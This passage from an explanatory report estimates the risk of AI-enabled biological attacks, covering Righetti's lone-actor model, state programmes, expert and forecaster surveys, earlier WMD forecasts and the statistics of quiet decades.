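| Biologists as unwilling as other graduates | 0.05% | 0.92% | 17 times |

An error that multiplies every rate by the same factor changes the absolute risk but not AI's relative effect. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention needs to know the absolute risk, which ranges in the first three rows from one epidemic in about 6,000 years to one in nine years.

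Even without AI, the highest rates imply a release about every 12 years, and no such release is publicly known. This is only modest evidence against those rates, because the technology to build viruses is fairly new and people might not notice a release that failed to spread.

AI's relative effect depends on how willing beginners are to attack compared with specialists. If nearly all the willing people are already biologists, teaching beginners adds few attackers. If biologists are no more willing than anyone else, beginners would make up almost all of the attackers in the AI scenario because there are so many of them.

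The model's estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that AI doubles attempts among people without doctorates. Righetti reasons that more people would try if they knew AI improved their chances. That is plausible, but no data support a factor of two over, say, 1.2 or five. One reviewer considered raising the attempt rate for the AI scenario but decided that doing so was too speculative.

Willingness and skill reinforce each other. In the simulation, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if the laboratory success rate of science graduates rises to 10 per cent, and below 33,000 if their attempt rate rises to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

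### An illustration for states

For states, the historical record gives a rate but not the number of new programmes that AI might cause. As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose that AI leads five more governments to start biological weapons programmes and that each programme lasts ten years, for a total of 50 programme-years.

At the historical rate of 0.46 new users per 100 programme-years, the expected number of states that mount a campaign against another country is 0.23 for five new programmes over the decade. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.23), or about 21 per cent. Uncertainty in the historical rate alone gives a range of 3 to 55 per cent. With two new programmes the chance would be about 9 per cent, and with ten it would be 37 per cent.

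The rate also depends on which period is relevant. There was no such campaign in the 339 programme-years after 1945. Adding half an event, a common way to estimate a rate from a count of zero, gives 0.15 per 100 programme-years and lowers the chance for five new programmes to about 7 per cent. This estimate seems a better guide to peacetime programmes today, though not to a government that builds the weapon during a war.

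Spread evenly over the decade, a 21 per cent chance is about 2.3 per cent a year, twice the figure for lone actors in Righetti's AI scenario. But the state figure counts any campaign against another country, however few people it kills, while the lone-actor figure counts only epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths.

### What experts and forecasters expect

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's model and made their own estimates in March and April 2025. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic was 0.1 per cent a year, rising to 0.6 per cent in the AI scenario. For the experts alone, the median rose from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent. They expected AI to raise the number of capable people from 75,000 to 350,000, while Righetti estimated a rise from 89,000 to 981,000.

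The reviewers had read a draft that explained the author's reasoning, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Individual estimates still differed widely, and some reviewers gave 90 per cent ranges that didn't overlap. One reviewer thought that living through COVID-19 would put people off biological weapons, while another thought that cuts to American science funding might make scientists more likely to turn to violence.

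A larger survey did not give its participants an author's estimate to start from. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters to estimate the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports a median expert estimate of 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

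These numbers resemble Righetti's but cover a different set of events. They should be higher because they include laboratory accidents and attacks by governments, but lower because they count only epidemics with at least ten times as many deaths. The two estimates also share some evidence, since several of the model's inputs come from the same survey.

The survey's condition about troubleshooting now looks less important. Models were already beating most individual virologists on a troubleshooting test in 2025, yet the laboratory trial that year found little benefit for beginners. The people whom Parry and colleagues surveyed agreed much more closely about biological risk after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. They may have learned something, but people who read the same evidence and opinions can also converge on a wrong answer.

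*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives much higher estimates, based on a late-2025 survey of 272 AI experts who each rated the risks in their own field. On average, those who rated weapons and cyberattacks gave a 21 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe this way by 2030, or 12 per cent if governments and companies took practical precautions. A 21 per cent chance over five years is equivalent to a constant chance of about 4.6 per cent a year.

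Most of the gap probably comes from the definition. The category covers every kind of weapon as well as cyberattacks, and losses of more than 100 billion dollars count as a catastrophe even if nobody dies. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. They also mention forecasting tournaments with estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent for the chance of a catastrophe by 2030. A forecast of catastrophe is of little use without its threshold, which was as high as 800 million deaths in some of these tournaments.

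### How earlier forecasts turned out

In a survey that the American senator Richard Lugar published in 2005, experts on weapons of mass destruction estimated a 50 per cent chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years, as Righetti notes. No such attack had caused mass death by 2010, but al-Qaeda in Iraq set off chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, which count as chemical attacks on a loose definition.

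Even on the strict definition, one quiet period is weak evidence against a forecast of 50 per cent, since the forecasters thought a quiet period was as likely as not. A sceptic who had put the chance at 5 per cent would have given a quiet five years a probability of 95 per cent, compared with the experts' 50, so the outcome favours the sceptic by less than two to one. A long series of such forecasts would be much more informative, but experts rarely answer the same question repeatedly for decades.

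Calculations of the risk of nuclear terrorism can differ widely. In 2006 the Harvard researcher Matthew Bunn published a model whose illustrative values gave about a 29 per cent chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within a decade. In 2009 the political scientist John Mueller listed 20 obstacles that terrorists would have to overcome. If they had a 50 per cent chance of overcoming each one, about one attempt in a million would succeed.

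Much of Mueller's result comes from the number of steps. If the chance of success at each step were 90 per cent instead of 50, an attempt would succeed 12 per cent of the time. The obstacles are also related, because a group skilled enough to overcome the first ten is much more likely than an average group to overcome the rest. Because of this problem, which Righetti warned reviewers about, the model's figure for success outside the laboratory applies only to people who have already succeeded inside it. A model with few steps has the opposite weakness, because one estimate that is too high can hide a real obstacle.

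The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a first major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the attack may occur, but none about how likely it is.

Committing to predictions before an attack is better than explaining it afterwards, when almost any explanation can be made to fit. But predictions about how the first attack will happen can't be scored until there has been one. Meanwhile, the nine predictions may help people decide which precautions to take first, though they can't show whether the annual risk is closer to 0.1 or 1 per cent.

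Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to assign probabilities to such scenarios. One group would write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, and insurance underwriters working independently would estimate the likelihood and cost of each. The US government already requires terrorism insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary attacks, such as a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. The proposed method could help with weapons that AI has yet to discover, but the underwriters would still have to guess how many people would want to use a new weapon, and a vivid story might make them guess too high.

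### Why quiet decades tell us little

If epidemics caused by lone actors occur independently at an annual rate r, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT). The following table applies this formula to the 0.15 per cent rate in Righetti's model and to rates ten times lower and higher.

| True annual rate | Chance of none in 30 years | Chance of none in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015% | 99.6% | 98.5% |
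| 0.15% | 96% | 86% |
| 1.5% | 64% | 22% |

Thirty quiet years are the most likely outcome at all three rates. Someone who initially thought the three rates equally likely would now give them probabilities of 38, 37 and 25 per cent, from lowest to highest. The evidence makes the highest rate somewhat less likely but hardly distinguishes between the two lower ones, even though one is ten times the other.

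Ruling out an annual rate of r with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3/r years without an event. That is 200 years for a rate of 1.5 per cent and 2,000 years for 0.15 per cent. Conditions would also have to stay the same throughout, but the tools for building viruses have changed enormously in the past 30 years, and AI is changing them again.

The same problem will make it hard to learn whether AI has raised the risk. In the model, the chance of a decade without an attack is 98.5 per cent without further AI help and 90 per cent in the AI scenario. Such a decade would therefore be almost no evidence that the warnings were wrong. An attack would be stronger evidence that AI had raised the risk, because it is about seven times as likely in the AI scenario, but that evidence would arrive only after people had been killed.

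Counting attempts would be far more informative than waiting for epidemics, because attempts are more common. The model's rates imply about 26 serious attempts worldwide in a decade even without further help from AI, while rates ten times lower imply two or three. Someone with complete records could tell which set of rates was closer within a few years. But police forces, intelligence agencies and AI companies each see only some of the attempts and often keep them secret. In the United States, state and local police don't have to tell the federal government when they stop a crime that appears ideologically motivated.
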